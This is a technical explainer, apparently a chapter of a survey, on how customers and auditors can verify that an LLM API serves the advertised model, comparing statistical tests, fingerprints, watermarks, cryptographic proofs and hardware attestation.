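### Ranking each reply

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proposes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The tester uses the reference model to generate many replies to the same prompt, typically 100, and finds where the service's reply ranks among them.

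To put replies in order, the tester needs a score for each. At every position in a reply, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. If the three tokens of a short reply ranked 1st, 1st and 3rd, the score is the average of the logarithms of those ranks, $(\ln 1 + \ln 1 + \ln 3)/3 \approx 0.37$. A low score means that the reply's tokens ranked near the top. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores and chose this one, called the log-rank, because it best separated models in their trials.

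The service's reply then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{\text{reference scores below } s\} + U \cdot \#\{\text{reference scores equal to } s\}\right)$$

where $s$ is the score of the service's reply, $m$ is the number of reference replies, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of 100 reference replies score lower and none ties, the rank is 0.30.

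If the service runs the same model, its reply is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a substitute tends to choose words that the reference model considers unlikely, the ranks bunch towards 1. The tester measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

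$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

This sorts the $n$ ranks and compares each with where it would be if all were perfectly spaced. For four prompts, perfect spacing gives 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. (A real audit needs many more than four.)

Zhu and colleagues report that, with the same number of requests, their test had higher power than the MMD test in every setting they tried, including quantized copies, further-trained copies, hidden system prompts and complete replacements. Their test also works with ordinary user questions, each sent once. The MMD test requires sending the same questions repeatedly, which a provider could notice.

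The test assumes, however, that the tester knows the service's exact settings. Anything that changes the wording, including a system prompt the provider is entitled to add, changes the ranks. This proved a serious weakness in later comparisons.

### When only a few replies come from another model

A test can detect a substitute model only if it samples at least one of that model's replies. If a provider substitutes 5% of replies at random, the chance that $n$ requests all reach the genuine model is $0.95^n$. A 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted reply requires 59 requests, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is below 5%. At a 10% substitution rate it requires 29 requests, and at 1% it requires 299. These figures assume that every request has the same independent chance of substitution. If the provider switches models only when its machines are busy, 59 requests sent at a quiet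 time may all reach the genuine model.

Recognising the few substituted replies is harder because honest providers also differ from one another. They choose different temperatures, add default system prompts, penalise repetition and run different software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) starts from the observation that these choices tend to shift all of an endpoint's replies together, whereas partial substitution makes a few replies stand out from the rest.

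Their test needs the named model's weights and scores each reply by how surprising that model finds it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with a 1% chance has 4.6. Some questions naturally have less predictable answers, so the test subtracts the average surprisal that the model itself would expect at each position:

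$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value, $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance, and $T$ is the temperature. A reply that the model itself wrote should usually score near zero and rarely above 3.

The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Collect, say, 200 replies to 200 different prompts.
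2. Find the one temperature at which the 200 scores add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that an unusual temperature or a default prompt causes.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties and levels of precision, and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the count it would exceed in only 5% of audits, and they used the largest count as the threshold. For 200 replies, the thresholds ranged from five to eight.

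This allowance for honest variation greatly improved the test. Without the adjustment for temperature, the test had no statistical power in three of four settings. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of their set of configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits of short replies. Including them cut this to 3.5%.

Mei and colleagues evaluated the test on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, all selling one of two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B, through OpenRouter. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest providers by mixing replies from cheaper or older models into genuine ones. With 200 requests, default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens, the chances of detection were:

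| Named model | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

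The last two rows are for the same substitute, the previous release of the named model, served by two companies. The test usually detects the substitute at one company and almost never at the other, so its power depends on how the provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. A provider that kept selling the previous release under the new model's name could have a good chance of avoiding detection.

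The test also allows only partly for system prompts. One endpoint openly added its own, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones. The researchers had excluded this endpoint from their group of 26, along with endpoints that used very low precision or ignored the requested temperature.

The other weakness is that nobody outside the providers knows whether those 26 endpoints served the models they advertised. The researchers relied on the providers' advertising and documentation, plus a short check that the temperature setting worked. Still, the low rate of flags is reassuring, since any hidden substitution would have tended to raise it.

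Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD and rank tests to the same set of honest configurations, with thresholds high enough to tolerate all of them. Neither test ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests of up to 30 tokens. Because Mei and colleagues adapted these competing methods themselves, an independent comparison might find that the tests perform better. Still, the result is consistent with what Cai and colleagues found, and there is a plausible reason for it. A test that measures the whole batch must tolerate any shift as large as an honest provider might cause, and a small share of substituted replies causes a smaller shift than that. API-TAIL looks like the best current option for open models, at under 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing per audit.

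### Identifying a model by its choice of tools

When a model acts as an agent, a service may return only an instruction such as "create calendar event" and no text. *AgentProv*, a paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues for the EMNLP 2026 conference, tests such services by looking at which tools the model chooses.

The test uses 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well. For example, a model asked to send an email might choose between Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo tools. The request does not favour any tool, the tool descriptions have similar lengths, and the tools appear in random order. Models still consistently choose some tools more often than others, presumably because of their training. The tester gives each task 50 times to the service and 50 times to the reference model, records how often each chooses each tool, and computes the MMD as in the yes-or-no example above.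 The tester then shuffles the service and reference labels within each task to get the p-value.

Wang and colleagues compared 36 checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, of between 0.5 and 14 billion weights each. The test told apart all 630 pairs. So did the MMD test and the rank test, which means that the new method's advantage lies elsewhere. To find it, the researchers took five models and added a system prompt without touching the weights, trying a single blank space, a short sentence ("You are a helpful assistant.") and a longer set of customer-service instructions. This made 15 trials per method:

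| Method | Trials in which it reported a different model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 1 of 15 | 7% |
| LLMmap, adapted | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| MMD test on text | 10 of 15 | 67% |

Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The true rate for tool choice could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, so these data do not show that it beats LLMmap. But the gap between tool choice and the MMD test is too large to be due to chance. Adding a single space made the MMD test reject three of the five models.

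These rejections were false alarms for a customer who wants to know which model answered, because the weights had not changed. A customer who cares about behaviour might still want the warning, since a hidden system prompt does change the replies. But the MMD test cannot distinguish a harmless added sentence from a different model. Testing both the text and the tool choices would help, because a hidden prompt is a likely explanation if only the text differs.

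Services report how many tokens a request contained, and a count that is consistently higher than the customer's own suggests that the provider has added to the request. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed in some way from the model's official format. They then ran three tests on nine endpoints. Seven passed the tool-choice test, two passed the rank test and one passed the MMD test. All five endpoints with extra tokens failed the MMD test, and four of them passed the tool-choice test. This suggests that hidden prompts caused many of the rejections, but nobody knows what the nine endpoints were running.

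Tool choice is a weak test when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test caught the switch if the genuine model answered 40% of requests or fewer, but not if it answered half. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the provider could avoid detection by serving the genuine model 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues say this limits the benefit of cheating. That seems to overrate the test, because a provider that can send half its traffic to a cheaper model undetected can save a great deal of money. The method also needs more requests than API-TAIL, at 1,000 per audit, though an audit still costs less than a dollar.

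### Marking the reasoning summary

Many services now hide the model's full reasoning and show a short summary of it beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a watermark in that summary. Unlike the tests above, the proposed system, SUMMARK, needs the provider's participation.

Before the service opens, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own list of words, covering about 30% of the vocabulary and overlapping little with the other models' lists. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use the listed words slightly more often. The provider switches on the add-on when the model writes a summary, but must not be able to copy it or learn the list. To check a summary $s$ of length $L$ that claims to come from model $m$,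 the auditor counts the listed words, $C_m(s)$, and computes

$$Z_m(s) = \frac{C_m(s) - \mu_m(L)}{\sigma_m(L)}$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the average and spread of that count in genuine summaries of the same length. A low value suggests that another model wrote the summary. The auditor can also compute the score for every model on file and name the likeliest author.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four small models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the watermarking system caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The best text classifier without a watermark averaged between 52% and 87%, depending on the subject. The watermark hardly affected the answers. For example, the largest model's mathematics score went from 50.3% to 50.6%.

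The watermark survived shuffled sentences and deleted words. Rewriting the summary with the help of another language cut detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. More worryingly, the provider could collect genuine summaries and train a cheaper model to imitate them. For one pair of models, the auditor accepted 63% of these forgeries.

This design can test an individual summary, but the customer usually cares more about the answer. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the named model write only the summary, and every check would pass. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that linking the two needs other evidence, such as hardware attestation. The system is impressively accurate on summaries, but without that link it gives little protection against a provider that deliberately cheats.

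### Closed models, recognisable tests and single replies

All of these methods need a trusted copy of the named model. The rank test and API-TAIL need the probability the model gives each token, which usually requires having the weights, and the developers of the best-known closed models do not release them. The MMD and tool-choice tests need only replies, so a tester can use the developer's own service as the reference. When Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with the same models bought from OpenAI, all nine passed.

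This arrangement checks the reseller but relies on trusting the developer. For the developer's own service, an outsider can only compare current replies with earlier ones, a use that Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. A difference would show that something had changed, perhaps because of an announced update, but not whether either set of replies came from the advertised model.

The dishwasher buyer is in an even worse position. They reach the model through a shopping app that adds its own instructions, and they can't send the model hundreds of prompts under known settings. The app's operator could run these tests, but the buyer would then have to trust the operator.

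Some tests are easier than others for a provider to recognise and send to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can easily recognise published exam questions by matching incoming prompts against a list. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, and it passed on tasks from its training but failed on new ones. They recommend keeping some tasks private and replacing them regularly. Ordinary questions asked once, as in the rank test and API-TAIL, are much harder to recognise, though a provider might still notice a new account that sends 200 unrelated questions in an hour.

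A business that has the weights of an open model may be able to avoid this problem. API-TAIL scores replies after they arrive and needs no special prompts, so the business could in principle score its own stored traffic, after recalibrating the thresholds for the kind of requests it sends. The provider would then have no test requests to treat differently.

Even a perfect result would describe the endpoint over the days of the test, not a particular customer's reply. API-TAIL scores replies individually, but its threshold of five to eight in 200 exists because honest services also produce a few odd-looking replies. *DiFR* (2025) observes that the MMD and rank tests check whether outputs fit a model's distribution without using the sampling seed, the starting number from which the software derives its random draws. Someone who has the seed can repeat the draws and check whether the named model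 would have written a particular reply.

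## Recomputing a reply or proving the computation

The simplest way to check a single reply is to give a copy of the named model the same prompt, settings and seed, and compare its output with the provider's reply. This requires the model's weights, so an outsider can do it only for open models. Even then, the wording can differ when the provider did use the named model.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

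Computers round the numbers inside a model, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip splits each long sum into parts and adds the parts in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the server is processing together, so other customers' traffic can change the rounding. *DiFR* notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, other requests can also affect which weights those are.

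The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token may alter the rest of the reply. *DiFR* cites an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

Software can fix the order of the additions so that a checker can require an identical result, but only if the provider and the checker use the same chips and software. Providers use many combinations of chips and software, so most checking methods accept small differences and look for larger ones.

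They also avoid generating the reply a second time. The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's finished reply to the reference model in one pass, and the model computes its own prediction for each position. An early difference therefore can't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished reply is also faster than generating one, because the chip can work on all the tokens at once. *DiFR* reports a throughput gain of three to five times.

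### Repeating the random draws

The method that gives *DiFR* its name, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to narrow down what an honest provider could have sent. Much of the software that serves models picks each token in three steps:

1. The model gives every possible token a raw score, known as a logit.
2. The software uses the seed to draw a random number for every token, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the score.
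3. The token with the highest total becomes the next word of the reply.

A checker with the same seed draws the same random numbers, so only rounding should separate the two sets of totals. The test measures how far the provider's token fell short of the checker's winner:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

$t^*$ is the provider's token, $\hat{t}$ is the checker's, $\ell$ is the score, $g$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose "slim" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.2, while "narrow" has a score of 4.6 and a random number of 1.1. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 5.2 and 5.7, so an honest service would write "narrow". If the reply contains "slim" instead, the gap is 0.5, which is probably too large to be a rounding error.

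In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the checker's exactly. The researchers then altered the service in several ways and averaged the gaps over batches of tokens. They report accuracy as AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and they considered only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. The test separated a 4-bit copy from the real model with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, about the length of a long chat reply. Subtler changes took more text. When the provider compressed only the model's stored data on earlier tokens (the KV cache) to 8 bits, the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or many replies for most customers.

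Differences in hardware weakened the test on one of the three models, a mixture-of-experts model called Qwen3-30B-A3B. The test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the provider and the checker used the same setup, but not when the honest comparison group included different chips. One widely used software library differed from the others by about as much as the 8-bit KV cache did, and the researchers say the user has to decide whether a difference of that size is acceptable.

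Checkers who lack the seed can still measure the probability the model assigned to each token, as the text-only tests do. *DiFR* reports that this method needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to catch changes such as quantization, and that a dishonest provider can defeat it. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its average matched the real model's, the method's detection rate fell almost to chance, though Token-DiFR still caught the copy.

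This check adds almost no overhead because the provider sends no extra data, but the provider must disclose how its software draws tokens and let customers set the seed. Without that cooperation, a customer can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draws, and check whether the provider always chose the top-scoring token. This finds honest mistakes, but a provider could serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other settings. The researchers also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects.

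Providers have good reason to run such checks on themselves to catch honest mistakes. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the service from choosing the model's most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Comparing the model's internal values

Two slightly different models usually choose the same next token, so a reply's text contains little information about the computation that produced it. The numbers inside the model contain far more. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send a fingerprint of the hidden state, the list of numbers the model uses to choose its next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 entries.

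Sending every list would take about 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens. TOPLOC instead uses one list every 32 tokens and keeps only its 128 largest entries, since rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. It then finds a polynomial that maps each entry's position to its value. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and the whole fingerprint is 258 bytes.

The checker runs the reference model over the finished text, finds its own 128 largest entries and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions. It checks the exponents first, which give the rough size of each number, and then the remaining digits. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

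Honest runs on different chips and software never produced more than 28 disagreements, while replies from a different model produced at least 125. Hidden system prompts, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos, produced at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, although Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics. That choice probably doesn't matter for swapped models or added prompts, because the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. It matters more for 8-bit copies, where they found only a small margin, and *DiFR* calls the single threshold unsuccessful at detecting quantization.

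*DiFR* introduces its own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the hidden state by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

Neither fingerprint detects a provider that writes the reply with a small model, runs the named model once over the finished text, and sends the named model's genuine hidden states. The provider could save a good deal of computation this way, since *DiFR* estimates that reading a text has three to five times the throughput of writing it. The paper nevertheless argues that this defeats the purpose of cheating, because the provider still has to run the large model. Combining either fingerprint with Token-DiFR closes most of the gap, since Token-DiFR tests whether the named model would have generated those words.

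Operators of a network can check a random sample of replies and punish cheats. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on text generated by untrusted volunteers' computers. TOPLOC was one of the checks on that text. The volunteers did not know which batches the validators would examine, and they lost deposited money when a batch failed. If validators check one batch in 20 and always catch a bad one, cheating becomes unprofitable once the penalty exceeds 19 times the gain from an undetected cheat. A customer who buys replies from an ordinary company usually has no such deposit to claim against.

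### A check for customers without the weights

Most customers could not run a 70-billion-weight model even if they had the file. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, move the hard part to a platform that connects users with people renting out computers. The platform trains a few small networks for each model in advance and gives each user a secret that the provider never sees. A check then goes as follows:

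1. The provider runs the named model on the prompt and takes its final hidden states.
2. It combines them with an encoded form of the secret, compresses the result to about four kilobytes with one of the small networks, and returns it along with the reply.
3. The user's software computes a label from the compressed data, and a second label from the prompt and the secret.
4. If the two labels are close enough, the reply passes.

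The small networks were trained to make the labels agree only on the named model's hidden states, so another model's states should give the wrong label. The secret is essential because, in an earlier design without it, a provider could work out the expected label and construct matching data without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.90% of the time.

Sun and colleagues tested five models of 13 to 70 billion weights against six smaller substitutes. The check wrongly rejected an honest provider 3.49% of the time on average and accepted a substitute less than 3% of the time. Each check took under a hundredth of a second, and a user can repeat the check over several prompts to reduce both error rates.

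The secret also has to stay hidden from the provider. Ong and colleagues point out that a provider could obtain a secret by signing up as a customer. Sun and colleagues consider a provider that collects many genuine responses under one secret and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The platform has to replace secrets to prevent this.

The check has a more basic limit because it uses the hidden states for the prompt and not for the reply. Passing shows that the named model processed the prompt, but a provider could then use a smaller model to generate the reply.

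### Sharing the checking among strangers

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose a network in which the members check one another. Their first version, from September 2025, splits a model's layers among groups of machines and handles each request like this:

1. A random draw that outsiders can verify picks one machine in each group to do the work and several others to check it.
2. The working machine commits to its hidden states using a Merkle tree. This hashes every number, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, the root. Publishing the root fixes all the numbers, and the machine can later reveal any one of them with a short proof that it belongs.
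3. When the reply is complete, the checkers run it through their part of the model in one pass. They commit to their own results before they see the worker's.
4. A program on a blockchain picks random positions, and the checkers must reveal their numbers there. A checker that skipped the work cannot do this, and loses a deposit.
5. The checkers vote on whether the worker's numbers are within tolerance.

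In a trial with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on two very different machines, 3.2% of the exponents in a hidden state differed between the two. When one machine ran a quantized copy instead, 16.6% differed. The protocol's limit for this check is 5%.

The paper estimates that verification costs about 1% as much as inference, but its experiments measure differences in hidden states, not cost. The estimate is also for a single pass, and every request has several checkers. With six, as in the paper's worked example, the cost would be about 6%. If reading a text has only three to five times the throughput of writing it, six checks would cost more than the original reply. The two estimates may apply to different server loads. A server that writes one reply at a time wastes most of its capacity, so reading costs very little by comparison. The difference is smaller on a busy server, which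 writes many replies together and wastes much less.

The claim that one honest checker is enough also depends on zero-knowledge proofs. If most of the checkers collude and approve a false reply, the honest one can overturn the vote only with a zero-knowledge proof that the computation was wrong. Wang, Qu and colleagues reject such proofs for everyday use because they require far too much computation for large models. Until that changes, the protocol in practice depends on an honest majority among the checkers for each request.

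### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a model's reply, it works in four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes every weight and reveals none.
2. The provider expresses the model as equations that use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers. One neuron with two inputs becomes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a large model needs billions of these.
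3. The provider computes the reply, commits to every intermediate value, and produces a proof that all the equations hold for this prompt, this reply and the committed weights. The proof answers random challenges that the provider could not have predicted when it made its commitments.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes neither the weights nor a powerful computer.

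A checker can verify the multiplication of two large tables of numbers with much less computation than repeating it. To test a claim that $C = AB$, the checker picks a random column $r$ and tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing $AB$. If the claim is false, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems such as zkLLM (2024) use a related but more elaborate method.

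Other operations are harder to express as equations. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, but addition and multiplication alone cannot test whether a number is negative. The provider has to split the number into bits and prove that each bit $b$ is 0 or 1, using the equation $b(b-1) = 0$. One comparison of 16-bit numbers therefore takes at least 16 equations.

Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones, requires exponentials and division for every pair of tokens. A 2,000-token text has about two million pairs, and the model repeats the calculation many times in every layer. Newer systems instead prove that each input and output appear together in an agreed table of values. According to Wang, Qu and colleagues, such lookups cut the data that zkLLM exchanges for these operations by 90%.

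Even so, the overhead is large. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, say that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Published timings for language models include:

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds, plus 986 for commitments | *DiFR* |
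| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | Anchuri and colleagues |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |

Sources disagree on whether zkLLM's 803 seconds is the time to produce a proof or to check one. Ong and colleagues report it as checking time, which would make the system too slow to be useful to an ordinary customer. *DiFR* reports it as proving time, which is almost certainly right, because Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM on the smaller Llama model and checked a proof in 2.36 seconds. The proof is only 183 kilobytes.

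Ong and colleagues also multiply the zkLLM figures by 2,000 to estimate that a 2,000-token reply would need weeks of computing. That estimate is probably too high, because a provider needs to commit to the weights only once and could in principle prove one pass over the finished text instead of a separate pass for each token. But several minutes per reply would still be too slow for a chat service.

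Proof systems are getting faster. Wang, Qu and colleagues say that one system, DeepProve, achieves a speed-up of 54 to 158 times on graphics chips, but they don't name the model or the baseline. In 2026, Anchuri and colleagues still considered full proofs infeasible for large models. Hardware attestation, which the next section covers, takes much less computation but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

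A proof also applies to a version of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers to fit the equations. This version differs slightly from the original, and Ong and colleagues say the rounding can lower its quality. The provider can't just attach a proof to a reply from its usual fast software, because rounding in that software may have led to different words.

### Checking a random path

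Anchuri and colleagues make proofs far cheaper by checking only a small random part of the computation. As before, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights. The provider commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the reply. The customer then picks one number in the model's output at random. The provider reveals that number, all the numbers in the previous layer that fed into it, and the weights that connect them. The customer recomputes it:

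$$a_j = \phi\left(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\right)$$

where $a_j$ is the number under test, the $a_i$ are its inputs, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function. If the result matches, the customer picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check one layer back, until the path reaches the prompt.

Starting from the output is important because two related models differ mostly in their later layers, and a path from the output to the prompt always crosses those layers. The researchers first considered testing numbers at random throughout the model, but many of those tests would have passed even if one model had been substituted for the other.

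For Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. The commitment was about 67,000 times faster than generating zkLLM's proof on the same machine. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, because it contains real weights and intermediate values. It therefore isn't zero-knowledge, and each check would reveal a little of a model that a developer wants to keep private.

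This faster method gives a weaker guarantee. The formal result covers a provider that runs a clearly different model and honestly reports that model's intermediate values. In the test on language models, the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the base version Meta built it from differed measurably in every block of layers, from 0.013 in the first to 0.267 in the last. A customer has to set a tolerance below such differences but above ordinary rounding error, and the gap between the two might be smaller if the provider ran an 8-bit copy of the model.

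The researchers also tried to break their own protocol by constructing false intermediate values that agreed with the real weights. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. They stress that better attacks may exist, and they leave open how to catch a provider that can falsify any value. If such a provider changed one of the 4,096 numbers in a layer, a random path would have at most a 1-in-4,096 chance of hitting it. A 95% chance of catching the change would take about 12,000 paths.

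This matters less to a company that checks thousands of replies than to the dishwasher buyer, who has only one to check. A provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model will eventually fail a check, and a heavy enough penalty could deter it from doing so.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for customers who can send the same request to two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the answers differ, the protocol repeatedly halves the computation to find the first step where they disagree. The customer then needs to check only that step to learn which provider was wrong.

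### How the approaches compare

The provider needs the weights in every case, so the second column lists who else does:

| Approach | Who else needs the weights | Cost | Reported errors | Can it check one reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The checker | One pass over the text | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy after 300 tokens | Yes, if the reply is long and the change large |
| TOPLOC | The checker | One pass, plus 8 bytes per token | None in tests; small margin for 8-bit copies | Yes, but a small model may have chosen the words |
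| SVIP | The platform, for training | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt | 3.49% of honest replies rejected; under 3% of substitutes accepted | It checks who read the prompt |
| VeriLLM | The checkers | Claimed 1% of inference per pass | 3.2% of exponents differed in an honest run, 16.6% with a quantized copy | Yes, with an honest majority |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Minutes for a 7-billion-weight model | Negligible chance of a false proof | Yes |
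| Random path | Nobody, but each check reveals some | Milliseconds, plus 3.4 megabytes | No substitute passed in tests | Yes, against a clearly different model |

For an open model, Token-DiFR with a fingerprint looks like the best choice, since it takes little compute and tests both the computation and the choice of words. Customers of closed models can't use it themselves, so they would need the provider to supply a proof or an auditor with access to the weights to run the check.

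### Linking the weights to a product name

A valid proof shows that a reply came from the weights behind a particular commitment, but not that those weights are the model the customer expected. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone computes the commitment correctly at the end of training and publishes it.

Anyone can check an open model's commitment by downloading the weights and recomputing it. If the weights are closed, the customer has to trust the developer that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. A developer could commit to a smaller model from the start, and every later proof would still be valid.

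The commitment is still useful because it stops the provider from changing models without anyone noticing. The hospital that approved one version after safety tests could confirm that its doctors' replies come from the same weights. Anchuri and colleagues mention a related fraud, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. If the auditor records the commitment of the model it tested, users can check their replies against it.

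The models behind a product name can change, so a customer checking an old reply would also need a dated record of which commitments the name covered on the day of the reply, signed by someone authorized to issue it.

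## Hardware attestation of the machine that ran the model

A provider can avoid the overhead of proving each calculation by showing what was running on the machine that performed it. Customers have to trust the hardware, but they do not need a copy of the model, so the provider can keep its weights secret. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE). For a language model, the TEE usually contains a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running in isolation on a shared server. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide this isolation.

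### From the chip maker's key to the customer's connection

Suppose the shopping app checks the machine before it sends the question about the dishwasher. In a typical design, the check works like this:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key. The certificates lead back to the maker's root key, which the app already has.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
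3. The software inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a hash of the new public key and a nonce from the app.
5. The app checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the published reference value for the expected software.
6. If everything matches, the app opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key from step 3 can complete.

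Without that key pair, a provider could run one genuine TEE, forward its reports to every customer, and answer their questions from an ordinary server with a cheaper model. A nonce would not prevent this, because the genuine TEE would sign a fresh report whenever a customer asked. Tying the connection to the report ensures that the machine that passed the check also receives the question.

The connection also prevents resellers from reading or changing the encrypted data they pass along. This helps the buyer only if the app on their phone does the checking. If the operator's server makes the connection, the buyer still has to trust the operator.

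The processor measures only what it loads at the start, so the software has to extend the check to the rest of the disk. In the method Cai and colleagues describe, the processor measures the core of the operating system and a small start-up program, and that program then verifies the disk. Their demonstration service linked to the start-up files so that a customer could recompute the measurement.

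### Adding the GPU

Most of a large model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, which the CPU's attestation report does not cover. If the GPU had no protection of its own, the machine's owner could read the conversation there or interfere with the calculation.

A second attestation chain covers the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on NVIDIA's chips. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report, which can be traced back to NVIDIA, just as the processor's report can be traced back to Intel. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs when a model needs several. The GPU releases the keys for these links only after its attestation passes.

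The customer can check both reports or leave the GPU's report to the software inside the processor's TEE. Tinfoil (2025), a company that hosts models in TEEs, describes the second approach, in which a verifier checks the AMD or Intel report, which in turn attests the GPU. This is sound as long as the measured software rejects a GPU that fails attestation. Someone outside the company has to read that software's code to confirm that it does.

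### Tying the weights to the measurement

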